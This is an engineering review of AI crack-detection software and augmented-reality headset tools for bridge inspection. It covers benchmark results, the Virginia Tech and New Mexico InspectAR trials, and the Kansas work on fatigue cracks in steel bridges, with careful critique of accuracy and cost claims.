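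A newer benchmark, OpenCrack, consists mainly of close-up images of pavements, façades and similar surfaces. An nnU-Net trained on it scores 54% IoU and 64% centreline IoU, ahead of three published models, including the one from OmniCrack30k. Its developers warn that the model does not work on wide-angle road scenes with plants, sky and vehicles.

Other recent work tests the software on a structure instead of a single picture. In *Enstrect* (2024), Benz and Rodehorst combined drone-style views from several angles and placed the damage on a 3D model. With a tolerance of 4 cm, the IoU for cracks exceeded 90%, but average precision was only about 45% when the program had to separate the damage into individual cracks. A 4 cm tolerance is good enough to guide an inspector to the right part of a girder, but too coarse to measure a crack's width. Benz and Rodehorst have since released *CrackStructures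 and CrackEnsembles* (2025), which includes 15 sections of five real structures, so that others can run similar tests.

### The InspectAR comparison

Gabbard and Sarlo graded crack-detection software by overlap and measured width. They compared InspectAR's combined method with five published models, first on 800 images that had not been used to train any of the six. The overlap scores (IoU and Dice) were similar for all but DeepCrack, which did very poorly. The InspectAR method often scored between 75% and 90%, but it scored zero on more images than the other models did, and the researchers did not yet know why.

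They then argued that overlap scores do not indicate inspection performance, which depends on crack width, and ran a second test. They photographed 15 cracks at three resolutions and chose five points on each crack, giving 225 measurements to compare with crack-ruler readings.

The second test showed differences between models that had scored similarly in the first. InspectAR's method had the smallest width errors at all three resolutions. It also had the fewest *empty points*, places where a person could measure the crack but the software had marked nothing. HrSegNet had scored about as well as the others on overlap, but it left far more points empty, especially at the lowest resolution. Researchers need to report empty points alongside width errors, because a model that misses the difficult parts of a crack can have a small average error on the rest.

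Gabbard and Sarlo describe their method as robust to changes in scale, but they tested a narrow range. Their lowest resolution was 13.33 pixels per millimetre, or 0.075 mm per pixel, ten times finer than in the 3-metre wall example. Even within this range, errors generally grew as the resolution fell. The comparison is good evidence that the combined method measures cracks better in close-up photographs, but it does not show how the method would perform on pictures taken from several metres away.

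### Measuring the same damage over time

*Long-term monitoring of damage progression using multi-view images from routine inspections* (2026) reports an error of 4.61% for a system from Seoul National University of Science and Technology. Photographs from successive inspections rarely show a defect from the same angle, which makes its growth hard to judge. The system builds a 3D model of the bridge from the first set of drone images and aligns later images with it. It then uses satellite positioning to convert pixels into physical units and calculates the area of each defect.

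The researchers followed cracks, spalling and water leakage on one prestressed concrete bridge for 120 days. According to Geo Week News' *Seoul National University of Science and Technology Develops an AI Framework*, the system's measurements of damaged areas differed from conventional manual ones by at most 4.61%. This figure is the error in area for damage the system had already found. It does not measure error in crack width or show that the system finds 95% of defects.

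This close agreement is impressive given how much inspectors' own area measurements vary. Slow growth could still be hard to detect, because an underestimate of 4.61% followed by an overestimate of 4.61% would make an unchanged patch seem to grow by about 10%. Geo Week News also notes that the method suits fairly flat surfaces and may be less accurate on strongly curved ones.

### What makes the software fail

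A crack's surroundings can affect how well software detects it more than the material does. nnU-Net's centreline IoU was about 73% on two sets of concrete images from inspection settings, but 12% on another set that was also almost entirely concrete. The images in that set are mostly of lower quality and include vegetation, supports and other parts of the structure. Benz and Rodehorst found a similar drop on photographs taken "in the wild" after disasters and other extreme events, where nnU-Net scored 13% and the best model 30%. Some of this drop may be due to poor ground truth, since one of the sets of photographs has roughly placed centrelines and labels the edges of spalled concrete as cracks.

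Many false alarms come from dark or narrow features that resemble cracks. One of the older models in the OmniCrack30k comparison marked a shadow on concrete as damage. InspectAR's grey-image step could make the same mistake, because it assumes that the darkest pixels belong to a crack and relies on the network to remove those that don't. Joints are another likely source of error. On masonry, where mortar joints form a grid of lines, nnU-Net scored 78% but DeepLabV3 only 20%, although both were trained on the same images.

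Benz and Rodehorst did not score stains, graffiti or joints separately, so their results don't indicate how often each one causes errors. Training on pictures of such features is one way to reduce these errors. One collection in OmniCrack30k includes 3,195 images that show crack-like marks but no cracks. But the researchers kept only images with cracks from another collection, so the benchmark gives little indication of how many false alarms to expect on a long stretch of sound concrete.

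Crack-detection models can miss both very thin and very wide cracks. Several models in the comparison missed the finest cracks, and most failed on one unusually thick crack, with only three marking any part of it. In his later thesis on how image quality and training data affect detection, Christian Benz found that his improved version of nnU-Net worked well on cracks between 1.3 and 24 pixels wide (*Thesis defense by Christian Benz*, Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, 2025). When the crack was only slightly darker than the concrete, the range narrowed to between 2 and 16 pixels. A 0.3 mm crack in the 3-metre photograph is 0.4 pixels wide, well below both lower limits. Moving closer helps with thin cracks but can push a wide crack past the upper limit, so no single distance suits all cracks.

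A model can also fail on a material missing from its training images. One model trained on concrete scored 78% on concrete but 8% on stone. Another, trained on asphalt, scored 69% on asphalt but 5% on concrete. A bridge owner who buys software developed for road surfaces should therefore test it on the bridge's own concrete or steel before relying on it.

Such failures can stay hidden if the test images are too similar to the training images. When Benz and Rodehorst compared the public collections, they found many of the same pictures under different names. Images from one asphalt set appeared three times in a larger collection, with copies in both its training and test parts. A model can do well on such a test by remembering pictures from training, even if it can't find cracks in new ones. Benz and Rodehorst removed the duplicates they found before assembling OmniCrack30k.

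Neighbouring photographs in drone surveys often show the same crack from slightly different positions, so removing exact copies is not enough to keep the training and test images separate. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) therefore assigns whole spans or sections of seven bridges to either training or testing. This is a fairer test than splitting the photographs at random, but a new span of a bridge used in training is still easier than a bridge that was not. An owner planning to use the software on a different bridge would learn more from a test that held back entire bridges.

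### Damage that photographs cannot show

A camera cannot record damage below the surface, such as the first cracks in the Memphis girder or delamination in concrete. A photograph may show an outward sign, such as a stain or a surface crack, but software cannot use it to measure how far the hidden damage extends.

Other instruments can help find damage. Sarlo and colleagues describe a Tennessee project that used ground-penetrating radar to locate delamination and displayed the results over the concrete in augmented reality. Someone still had to process the radar data and line up the display by hand.

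Inspectors have traditionally found loose concrete by tapping it and listening for a hollow sound, and AI can analyse that sound too. *Seoul turns to AI to spot falling concrete risks on bridges, overpasses* (Lee, 2026) describes a device from the Seoul Facilities Corporation that does this while the inspector stays on the ground. In tests at two bridges, 106 of 107 measurement points matched damaged areas that conventional detailed inspections had identified. This is promising for a kind of damage that image software cannot detect directly, but it does not show how often the device raises false alarms on undamaged concrete. The corporation plans to make the equipment lighter before gradually introducing it on the bridges it manages.

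## Virginia Tech's headset trials in Virginia and New Mexico

Engineers at Virginia Tech put crack-detection software into a headset application and tested it with students and working inspectors, first for Virginia's transportation department and then for New Mexico's. They ran a controlled experiment and a short field test in Virginia. For the New Mexico project, they developed the application further, named it InspectAR and took it twice to a bridge in Socorro. Only the Virginia experiment produced figures for how accurately people measured with the headset.

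### Five ways to measure a crack

Sarlo and colleagues had each student measure the same five patches of cracked concrete in five ways. Three patches were on full-size bridge girders, and two were on smaller beams that the university's laboratory had loaded until they failed. The researchers showed the students where each patch was, so the students did not have to search for damage. For each patch, the students recorded the width of the widest crack and the length and height of the cracked region. The researchers multiplied the length by the height to get an area.

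1. *Tape.* The participant uses a folding ruler, a crack comparator and a notepad, as inspectors do now.
2. *Manual AR.* The participant taps the concrete at the ends of the cracks. The headset places a red virtual ball at each spot and draws a blue box around them all. To measure width, the participant enlarges a ball until its edges line up with the crack's.
3. *Human refines software.* The participant photographs the patch, and the software places the balls. The participant can then move or resize them and add others.
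4. *Software refines human.* The software draws a line along the crack. The participant places balls, which snap to the line, and the software sets the width.
5. *Fully automated.* The software does all the measuring. The participant can only accept the result or take another photograph.

A person therefore has the final say on width in the first three methods, and the software sets it in the last two.

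The participants were 20 students with an average age of 25. Each used all five methods in a session of about three hours. The researchers varied the order so that practice and tiredness would not favour any one method. After each method, the students filled in the NASA Task Load Index and the System Usability Scale, a ten-item questionnaire about ease of use.

Two working inspectors also took part, but they ran out of time for the last two methods. The researchers left them out of the statistical analysis.

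### Time, workload and usability

Students were significantly faster than with a tape in only two methods, "software refines human" and full automation. Sarlo and colleagues put the time saved by high automation at about 20%. Some of that time was saved because neither of the two faster methods required students to measure the crack's width. Manual AR and "human refines software" took about as long as the tape.

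Workload followed a similar pattern. On average, students rated all four AR methods as less demanding than the tape, but the difference was statistically significant only for the two more automated ones. The other two came close, with *p*-values of 0.015 and 0.025 against a threshold of 0.01. (A *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the methods were really equal.)

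The researchers used a significance threshold of 0.01, which is the usual 0.05 divided by the number of methods (five), because they were making several comparisons, any of which could look significant by luck. But five methods form ten pairs, and correcting for all ten would have lowered the threshold to 0.005. The time saving for "software refines human" (*p* = 0.007) would then not have been significant. The savings are probably real, but an experiment with 20 people does not establish them firmly.

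Usability scores did not differ significantly between the methods, which is a good result for the headset given the glare and trouble with hand tracking. The students most often chose manual AR as their favourite, followed by the method in which a person refines the software's output, then the tape. Some doubted the accuracy of the measurements, and some disliked how the balls snapped to the line. The students did not prefer the methods that saved the most time and effort.

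### Errors in area and width

Three of the four AR methods measured area about as accurately as the tape. The fully automated method underestimated it by an average of about 2.5 square feet, which errs on the unsafe side because it makes damage look smaller than it is.

In both the full automation and "human refines software" conditions, the software first outlined the damage. When students could move the outline's points, their area measurements were about as accurate as those made with a tape. When they could only retake the photograph, the measured area stayed too small. They may not have noticed what was missing, or no photograph may have captured all of the damage. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

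Width was a bigger problem. All four AR methods had significantly larger width errors than the tape, and they underestimated how wide the cracks were.

| Method | Time compared with tape | Workload compared with tape | Area error | Mean width error added to tape's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual AR | Similar | Lower, not significant | Similar to tape | About 0.2 inches |
| Human refines software | Similar | Lower, not significant | Similar to tape | About 0.2 inches |
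| Software refines human | Faster | Lower | Similar to tape | About 0.8 inches |
| Fully automated | Faster | Lower | About 2.5 square feet too small | About 0.8 inches |

Even the smaller of these errors, 0.2 inches (about 5 mm), is large for a bridge inspector. The bridge-deck limits that Karaaslan's team used class any crack wider than 3.2 mm as severe, so an 8 mm crack recorded as 3 mm would not be classed as severe.

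However, the figures probably exaggerate the errors to expect on an ordinary bridge. The researchers warn that some of the cracks were up to 3 inches wide, far wider than inspectors normally see in service. Missing one such crack would not fully explain a gap of 0.8 inches, because recording a 3-inch crack as zero would add only 0.6 inches to an average over five patches. The gap therefore suggests large errors on at least two patches. Finding the error on a 1 mm crack would require a separate test.

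Using the researchers' own tape measurements as ground truth also favours the tape. As a check, the team compared each student's AR results with that student's tape results and found a similar pattern. The students' inexperience therefore doesn't explain the errors, although both comparisons treat a tape measurement as correct.

Automation did not make the measurements more consistent either. With a tape, the coefficient of variation between students was 10% to 40%, depending on the patch. This is at the low end of what Washer's team found among inspectors, who also had to locate the damage. Area measurements varied much more under full automation than under any other method, and width measurements varied much more whenever the software set the width. With only five patches, the researchers could not test these differences statistically.

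### Why the software made cracks look smaller

Most of the error came from detection. The software tended to miss the thinnest and thickest parts of a crack, so its outline was too short. If it missed the widest point, the recorded maximum width was too small, even when the software had measured the rest correctly. The researchers describe the width errors as sporadic, with results either very accurate or completely off, so the average error of 0.8 inches is a poor guide to any single measurement.

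As with other crack-detection models, no single distance worked for every crack. In close pictures, the software found some cracks only 0.02 inches wide but did poorly on those half an inch or wider, and the student had no way of knowing which distance was best.

Manual AR involved no crack detection, so detection mistakes can't explain its 0.2-inch error. The researchers suspect that people misjudge the size of a virtual ball against a real crack. They recommend that inspectors keep using a crack comparator to measure crack width.

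### Students and inspectors disagreed

Unlike the students, the two inspectors in the laboratory found the AR methods more demanding than the tape, rated them slightly less usable and took longer with them on average. One preferred the tape and the other manual AR. Both said the software was accurate when it worked but often failed to detect cracks.

Sarlo and colleagues attribute the inspectors' ratings to years of practice with a tape. They consider the students a fairer test because they were new to both tools, and they conclude that headsets could reduce the mental load of an inspection. Two inspectors are too few to settle the matter, but inspectors are the people who would use the headset, and the students' inexperience with a tape makes it look worse than it is for experienced users.

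Their own results support this objection. With traditional tools, the inspectors did better than the students, but with the headset the two groups did about equally well. A transportation department that replaced tapes with headsets would lose some of the benefit of its inspectors' skill, at least until they became as skilled with the headset. That may not take long, since the participants had only about 30 minutes of AR training.

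### Whether hybrid methods are best

Sarlo and colleagues conclude that hybrid methods, in which the inspector can refine the software's marks, gave the best combination of results. In his dissertation, *Human Computer Interaction Design for Assisted Bridge Inspections via Augmented Reality* (2024), Alan Smith, a graduate student on the team, also describes methods that let the user correct the software as the most favourable. He found that more automation reduced time and workload but significantly increased measurement error.

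This holds when the alternative is full automation, because human correction removed the large error in area, but it is harder to defend when the alternative is a tape measure. The human-refines-software method was less accurate than a tape on width, no faster and not significantly less demanding. It also did about as well as manual AR, so the crack-detection software added little measurable benefit in the experiment. The software-refines-human method saved time and effort without losing accuracy on area, but its width errors were as large as those of full automation.

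A better combination might use the software for length and height and a comparator for width. The team's field version does this, but nobody has timed it against a tape. Using the comparator would reduce the time saving, since part of that saving came from not measuring width.

In their later report for New Mexico, Gabbard and Sarlo write that participants in the student experiment performed "at least as well" with AR as with a tape measure. This was true of area for three of the four AR methods, but not of width for any of them.

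### Registration error

The headset has to measure a crack and also draw the result in the right place. The software traces the crack in a flat photograph, so the application must calculate which point on the concrete each pixel shows.

The standard solution is to reverse a formula that converts positions in the world into positions in the image. This requires knowing the properties of the camera's lens, the camera's position on the headset and the position of the wearer's eyes. Small errors in these values produced offsets of 2 to 4 inches in the team's first tests. Other researchers had reduced the error, but their methods required an extra eye calibration for each user.

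The Virginia Tech method uses the calibration that the HoloLens 2 already has:

1. The application creates a temporary virtual canvas in front of the wearer and projects the photograph onto it. Every pixel now has a position in three dimensions.
2. It draws a straight line from the camera's focal point through the pixel's position on the canvas.
3. It extends the line until it hits the *mesh*, a 3D model of nearby surfaces that the headset builds with its depth sensor.
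4. It draws the mark where the line and the mesh meet.

If *F* is the focal point and *C* is the pixel's position on the canvas, the mark goes at

*P* = *F* + *t*(*C* − *F*)

where *t* is the number that places *P* on the mesh. To get a crack's width, the application does this for a point on each edge of the crack and measures the distance between the two marks. It does not need to convert pixels to inches, which would work only if the surface were flat.

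The remaining offset of about 0.02 inches is as wide as the thinnest cracks in the team's examples, so a line could appear just beside one of those cracks instead of on top of it. An inspector would still have little doubt about which crack the line marked.

### Drift

Drift arises because the headset estimates its own position from its cameras and sensors. Microsoft says its standard tracking can be off by up to 10%. After a 10-metre walk, the headset may place the wearer 9 to 11 metres from the start, and the virtual marks shift accordingly.

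To reduce this drift, the team used Microsoft's World Locking Tools, which attaches invisible anchors to recognisable features, such as the corner of a concrete pavement, and corrects the wearer's position against the nearest ones. The researchers tested it on the Virginia Tech campus by placing virtual cubes on objects such as a bike rack, walking back and forth along a 1,100-foot line and returning to each cube. The cubes had moved about 6 inches on average, whereas an uncorrected error of 10% over that distance would be 110 feet.

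The marks also have to last until the next inspection. The team placed virtual objects around a steel bridge near the campus and came back several times during the semester. The headset restored all of them in the right places, even though the trees had lost their leaves between visits in October and November and the light was much dimmer. It took 15 to 20 seconds to recognise the bridge.

Six inches of drift is acceptable for leading an inspector back to a crack but too much for judging whether the crack has grown. If last year's outline, displayed over the concrete, stops two inches short of the end of today's crack, the crack may have lengthened by two inches or the outline may have drifted. Sarlo and colleagues suggest having the software realign old outlines with the crack it detects in the new photograph, but they have not built this.

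Drift does not affect new measurements, which rely on the mesh of the surface directly in front of the wearer.

### Sunlight, flashlights and waiting

Microsoft optimised the HoloLens 2 for indoor use, and the team had problems with it outdoors. Sunlight can interfere with the infrared sensors that track the wearer's hands, so the headset may register a finger beside its true position. The application can display a virtual glove so that the wearer can see the offset and adjust. Depending on the temperature, the battery lasted one to two hours, which may be too short for a full inspection.

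Shade also caused problems. When three Virginia inspectors tried the final prototype on a concrete bridge in Roanoke, it was so dark underneath that they needed a flashlight to see the crack. The beam lit only a small part of the crack at a time, and the software detected only that part. This makes the crack look shorter than it is, the same kind of error as in the experiment but with a different cause. A wider lamp would probably fix it.

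The wireless link causes most of the three- to eight-second wait for a result. The crack-detection model needs about 0.2 seconds and the clean-up steps another one or two, while a full-resolution photograph takes 1.8 to 6.6 seconds to reach the laptop. A small, low-resolution image arrives in half a second or less but may not show fine cracks. The connection worked up to about 500 feet outdoors. It failed in the stairwells of a concrete building, so heavy parts of a bridge might block it too.

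The Roanoke inspectors nevertheless liked the application. After about 15 minutes of training, they found it easier to navigate than InspectX, the tablet software their department uses, and they thought having both hands free made it safer. Each crack took two to three minutes to record, including delays from bugs. The inspectors asked for larger text, a way to delete defects and a display of how measurements had changed since the last inspection. Reflections on the inside of the lenses distracted them, and one inspector who had had hand surgery struggled with the flat-palm gesture that moves the menus.

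### Two visits to a bridge in Socorro

For the New Mexico trials, the researchers chose a concrete bridge about 440 feet long that people could examine from below without disturbing traffic. On August 29, 2024, five inspectors from two districts and four other transportation staff tried InspectAR there. On February 20, 2025, three of the inspectors returned with five officials.

Gabbard and Sarlo guided the inspectors to particular cracks, so the trials did not test whether the headset helps anyone find damage. They collected opinions through observation and interviews. Reactions were very positive on both visits, and one participant who did not consider himself "tech savvy" found the application easy to use. People tend to be polite to visiting researchers, so the specific complaints are more useful than the general praise.

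The hard hat with the built-in headset was heavy. The headset had trouble tracking some women's hands, possibly because of their rings. Many inspectors expected to see one screen floating in front of them and did not realise that they had to turn their heads to see the rest of a large display. They also made small, natural gestures, as if pressing a real button, and the headset often failed to register these because they were not exaggerated, as an experienced user's would be.

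The software did worse on the bridge than in the laboratory. Changes in light, background textures and the way inspectors took photographs reduced its accuracy, and the network connection sometimes dropped. Gabbard and Sarlo concluded that laboratory tests alone can overstate performance. Their field tests took place in mild, partly cloudy weather, so they did not cover strong sun or the use of winter gloves.

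### Why inspectors now select the crack

Some of the inspectors and engineers expected more automation than InspectAR offered. They thought the software should scan the whole bridge as the inspector walked and highlight every defect, and they found it too limited because a person had to point out the cracked area first. Gabbard and Sarlo suspect that AI companies' sales pitches had raised these expectations.

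When the team showed participants the crack-detection software running without guidance, graffiti and delaminated concrete caused it to mark many cracks that did not exist. Watching these errors for a few minutes corrected participants' expectations more than an explanation of the design had.

In the version tested in 2025, the inspector takes a photograph and then draws a box around the crack by pointing and pinching. The laptop crops the photograph to the box, looks for a crack there and returns the crack's maximum width. As in Karaaslan's design, limiting the search to the box should reduce false alarms.

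Inspectors' rules for counting cracks were another reason for the box. An inspector may classify and even measure two nearby cracks differently if they belong to different parts of the structure. Software given only a photograph of concrete cannot make that distinction. The drawback of the box is that InspectAR cannot help with cracks the inspector overlooks.

### Measuring from several feet away

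The team originally designed the application for work at arm's length. Inspectors often mark the ends and widest point of a crack with dots of spray paint, so the team had them touch the concrete to place virtual dots. In trials, this took more steps than using a ruler and was no more accurate.

They therefore turned to measuring cracks from 3 to 6 feet away, which is difficult with a ruler. If this works, an inspector can sometimes avoid setting up and climbing a ladder, which takes up a substantial part of many inspections. For cracks within reach, the inspector uses a ruler and types in the result. The February participants saw the most value in using the new feature for hard-to-reach places.

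InspectAR's accuracy on a bridge remains unknown. Gabbard and Sarlo describe it as accurate to less than a millimetre, but they compared models using close-up photographs. Rostami's software was badly wrong from about 4 feet, although InspectAR uses a different camera and method and may do much better. The inspectors in Socorro measured cracks by hand before trying the application, so a direct comparison was possible, but Gabbard and Sarlo did not publish one.

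Inspection guidelines may also be an obstacle. Sarlo and colleagues note that inspectors currently have to work at arm's length, and that measuring from several metres away would require a change to the guidelines.

### When the software fails

Both versions of the application let the inspector keep working without the software. Engineers call this *graceful degradation*, which means that the rest of a system remains usable when one part fails. The Virginia team had reason to insist on it, because inspectors in its surveys were wary of new devices after earlier ones had not worked out.

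An inspector who dislikes a result can retake the photograph, mark the crack by hand or type in a measurement from a tape. Inspectors can also ignore the crack-detection software altogether. The application suggests a condition state from the measurements, but the inspector makes the final choice. Typing on a virtual keyboard is slow, so Sarlo and colleagues suggest dictation, although Smith had found voice commands impractical for entering data in an earlier study.

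These alternatives help only if the inspector realises that the software has failed. That is easy when no line appears on the concrete, or when the line stops halfway along the crack. A wrong width is harder to spot because InspectAR marks every crack it finds with a line of the same thickness and shows the width only as a number in a menu. At arm's length, the inspector can check that number with a comparator in a few seconds, but there is no quick way to check it from 6 feet away, where the feature is supposed to be most useful.

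The student experiment fits this account. When participants were able to correct the area, they did so well because they could see that the blue box didn't cover the damage. Drawing the crack at its measured thickness would give inspectors a similar chance to notice a wrong width.

### Efficiency and cost

Neither field trial compared inspection times with and without the headset. In New Mexico, the inspectors were still learning the application. After about six months away from it, they remembered more than the researchers had expected, but they were much slower with it than its developers. Gabbard and Sarlo estimate that inspectors would need 5 to 10 hours of practice, spread over several days, before a comparison with manual inspection would be fair.

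The researchers expect most of the time savings to come in the office. New Mexico inspectors said they spent most of their office time compiling field notes into a spreadsheet, which InspectAR can produce automatically. The team confirmed that the conversion works using randomly generated records, but the test did not measure how many hours it saves.

Sarlo and colleagues assumed that the headset would save one hour per inspection in Virginia, worth $30. A headset costs about $5,000, and the laptop and router another $2,000. Including a few hours of training, the equipment would pay for itself after roughly 240 inspections, which they consider less than a year's work. The estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed hour. If the real saving were 30 minutes, it would take about 470 inspections, and any time lost on the bridge would increase that number.

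### Virginia's decision

The Virginia transportation department's Structure and Bridge Division reviewed the results and decided against using the system. It did not consider an AR platform "sufficiently ready for bridge safety inspections in real-world conditions", and objected that the research covered only one company's proprietary headset. The report lists no immediate benefits from implementing the results.

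The division agreed to put further development before a research committee that considers which projects to fund, and asked for a non-proprietary system that would support all the types of data inspectors collect. It also wanted to settle how the state would buy, secure and manage the headsets, laptops and routers. These questions matter because the agency has about 21,000 bridges and culverts, according to VTRC's *Mixed Reality-Assisted Element Level Inspection and Documentation*. The division postponed work on other types of damage, such as corrosion and spalling, until these steps were complete.

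The decision seems right given the evidence. The inspectors liked the application, but the only accuracy measurements came from a laboratory experiment in which every headset method made cracks look narrower than they were. The field version avoids the worst of this error by going back to the crack comparator, but nobody has yet shown that this version is faster or more accurate than a tape and a tablet.

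Other states are continuing similar work. The Kansas Department of Transportation's *Human-centered Steel Bridge Inspection enabled by Augmented Reality and Artificial Intelligence* is a $600,000 study with California, North Carolina and Texas as partners. Neither Virginia nor New Mexico is taking part. The researchers aim to detect, measure and document damage to steel bridges, including fatigue cracks. Caltrans gives September 2027 as the completion date in a 2026 note of the same title.

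## Headset tools for fatigue cracks in steel bridges

The Virginia Tech application measures cracks in concrete after an inspector has found them. On steel bridges, finding the crack is often the hard part, and engineers at the University of Kansas have been building a headset tool to help. They first tried to detect a crack by its movement under traffic. This worked in the laboratory but not on real bridges, so the team now relies on image recognition.

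### How fatigue cracks grow and move

A fatigue crack forms where traffic bends the same piece of steel many thousands of times, usually at a weld or a hole, where stress concentrates. Each heavy vehicle can lengthen it slightly. *Computer Vision and Augmented Reality for Human-Centered Fatigue Crack Inspection* (Mojidra, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes tests on a half-scale bridge girder. A crack appeared in a weld after 21,000 load cycles, and by about 1.7 million cycles it had spread into the *web* (the girder's upright plate) and split into two branches.

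When a truck crosses, the steel also stretches or bends, which pulls the two faces of the crack apart. The gap closes when the truck has gone and the steel springs back. In the Kansas girder, the movement came from the bracing between girders. Neighbouring girders sag by different amounts under a truck, so the brace that joins them pushes and pulls the web sideways.

With no load on the bridge, a fatigue crack may be only a hairline. Many other marks on steel look like cracks, including rust stains, scratches and the edges of bolts. Mojidra's team cites an earlier neural network for steel that mistook weld edges and handwriting for cracks. The Kansas method uses the fact that a crack, unlike a scratch, opens when a truck passes.

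### Detecting a crack by its motion

The method has six steps:

1. The inspector looks at a spot where cracks tend to form and records a video of up to 10 seconds with a HoloLens 2 headset, while traffic loads the bridge several times.
2. The headset sends the video to a computer over a local wireless network.
3. The software picks several thousand points where the brightness changes sharply, and follows each one from frame to frame.
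4. It draws a small circle around each point and measures the distance between every pair of points inside the circle.
5. It marks the pairs whose distance varies by more than a threshold. Two points on the same side of a crack move together, while two points on opposite sides move apart and back.
6. The headset displays the marked points as dots on the steel. The inspector switches between results for several thresholds and chooses one.

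If *p* and *q* are the positions of two points in the image, the software marks the pair when

standard deviation of |*p*(*t*) − *q*(*t*)| over the video > threshold

When the inspector's head moves sideways, both points shift equally, so the distance between them doesn't change. An earlier version tracked each point's movement separately, so it first had to remove the camera's motion from every frame. That could take five minutes for a six-second video, compared with about 30 seconds for the new method.

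No single threshold works everywhere, so the researchers leave the choice to the inspector. In a test on a small steel plate, the dots still covered the whole area at a threshold of 0.07 but gathered around the crack at 0.09. On the girder, the right value was 0.4.

Choosing the threshold is easier when the inspector knows where the crack is. As the threshold rises, the pairs that vary most are the last to disappear, so a cluster of dots might remain even on uncracked steel. The researchers tested only cracked specimens, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

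### Laboratory results

The marked area had an IoU of 73% with the ground truth on the plate and 66% on the girder. The earlier version scored 38% and 35% on the same tests. These scores are not comparable with those of crack-segmentation models, because Mojidra and colleagues used a band 70 pixels wide around the crack as the ground truth. On the girder, they counted only the branch that moved most, so the girder score does not measure whether the method can find the other two branches.

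The team then varied the load on the girder and filmed the crack from two angles. The table gives seven of the ten loads. The standard truck that American engineers use in fatigue design corresponds to a load of 7.8 kilonewtons (kN) on this specimen, which falls between the third and fourth rows.

| Maximum load | Crack opening | IoU, first angle | IoU, second angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 kN | 0 mm | 0% | 0% |
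| 4.4 kN | Under 0.5 mm | 0% | 42% |
| 6.7 kN | 0.6 mm | 34% | 44% |
| 8.9 kN | 0.7 mm | 40% | 43% |
| 11.1 kN | 0.9–1.0 mm | 72% | 44% |
| 13.3 kN | 1.0–1.2 mm | 68% | 68% |
| 22.2 kN | 1.8–2.2 mm | 62% | 69% |

The paper concludes that accuracy is satisfactory under the standard truck, though it describes an IoU of 40% as good for locating a crack but not for covering it. Under that load, the dots could lead an inspector to the crack but would be a poor guide to its length.

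The method detected nothing when the crack did not open, so it needs traffic to open the crack. This could be a problem during inspections that close a lane, since the closure reduces the load on the bridge. The camera angle also matters. At 4.4 kN, the software found part of the crack from one position and none of it from the other.

Smooth or dimly lit steel is also likely to cause problems because the software needs visible texture to track, so the researchers added lamps in both laboratory tests. They did not test different amounts of camera shake. Sideways movement cancels out, but movement towards the steel enlarges every distance in the picture. If an inspector one metre away sways 3 cm towards the steel, the distance between two points 35 pixels apart grows by about one pixel, which might be enough to produce false dots.

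### Why the motion method failed on real bridges

The four-state project that Kansas leads is developing this tool further. Kansas DOT's *Transportation Pooled Fund Program Quarterly Progress Report* for January to March 2026 says that when the researchers applied the motion method to video from real bridges, traffic opened the cracks too little for the software to detect. The team then stabilised the video and used a neural network to exaggerate small movements, but still could not see any motion in the crack.

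The researchers concluded that motion-based methods are not effective in real bridge inspections. They show only one crack and do not state how many they filmed or how far each one opened, so the method might still work on some bridges. But in the laboratory it worked consistently only when the crack opened by more than 0.5 mm, about the thickness of a fine pencil lead. An inspector looking at the right spot could probably see a gap that wide without software.

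Official descriptions differ because the change of method is recent. In a note published in May 2026, Caltrans, California's transportation department, still described a plan for a two-stage tool, in which image recognition finds areas that may be cracked and the motion method then examines them more closely.

### Recognising cracks by their appearance

The Kansas team's current software examines each video frame separately. Three versions of YOLOv8, a widely used image-recognition network, each estimate which pixels belong to a crack. A smaller network, which the team calls MetaCNN, combines the three estimates.

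The combined network found about 42% of the cracks in its test images, with an average IoU of 44%, according to Kansas DOT's report for the last quarter of 2025. Kansas DOT describes this as an improvement on the 37% from an earlier, similar combination, but it had reported 49% for a different combination in the previous quarter. The team had 680 crack images and set aside a tenth of its data for testing, which suggests a test set of only about 68 images.

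The 30 inspectors at Purdue found 65% of the cracks on painted steel, but they searched real specimens, so the two percentages are only loosely comparable. Image recognition on steel can do better than 42%, since the detector that Kompanets and colleagues tested missed only about 10% of cracks in its photographs. The Kansas researchers attribute part of the difficulty to cracks taking up so little of each picture. They have since reported that the software can follow a crack through a field video, but gave no accuracy figure.

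The software does better on corrosion, which covers larger areas. In Kansas DOT's report for April to June 2026, it separated corroded from sound steel with an IoU of 92.5%. It was much less accurate at grading the damage, scoring 44.4% for the middle grade, "poor". For the worst grade, which includes holes and lost steel, the smallest of the three YOLOv8 networks did better alone than the combination.

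### New Mexico's image-based tool

A headset tool from the University of New Mexico uses a simpler kind of image recognition and needs no second computer. Malek, Mohammadkhorasani and Moreu (2022) describe the tool, which they designed for concrete, in *Methodology to integrate augmented reality and pattern recognition for crack detection*. The tool marks cracks in red while the inspector looks at the surface, so the inspector can immediately compare each mark with the real crack.

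The tool uses the Canny algorithm, a 1986 method for finding edges in images. The algorithm converts the image to greyscale, smooths out noise and measures how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel. It keeps strong edges, and weak ones only if they connect to a strong one. The researchers chose it because it needs no training images and uses much less computing power than a neural network.

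Even so, the headset required a simpler algorithm, which lowered accuracy by up to about 9.5% on the first HoloLens and 7% on the HoloLens 2. In return, the inspector doesn't need a wireless connection or have to wait for a photograph to reach a laptop, the step that accounted for most of the delay in Virginia.

The researchers measured recall and precision on both headsets while varying crack width, the algorithm's thresholds, camera mode and headset position. These tests can show how well the tool detects cracks under different conditions, but not whether an inspector finds more cracks with it.

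An edge detector would probably struggle on steel because it marks any sharp change in brightness, and a steel girder has many edges that are not cracks. An inspector could reject the false marks, but would have to do so at every bolt and weld. The case for avoiding neural networks has also weakened since 2022. By September 2025, the Kansas team had demonstrated a neural network for steel cracks in its headset application, which until then had used a model made for concrete.

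### What the four states are building

The project is developing one application for headsets and another for tablets. With the headset, the inspector photographs the steel and sees the detected damage drawn over it. The application stores each result with its date and location, so an inspector can return later and see earlier findings. A sharing feature lets several inspectors see what one headset has detected.

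The tablet application is meant to work the same way, and also to display damage found in drone video. It is less advanced. The team has tested parts of it indoors, including by building a 3D model of a backpack in the corner of a room.

Caltrans hopes that drones will eventually let inspectors look for fatigue cracks from a distance, which would avoid lane closures and the cost of the trucks that lift inspectors under a bridge. Federal rules would have to change first, according to the note. The software misses more than half of the cracks in its test images, so its results would be a weak argument for changing those rules.

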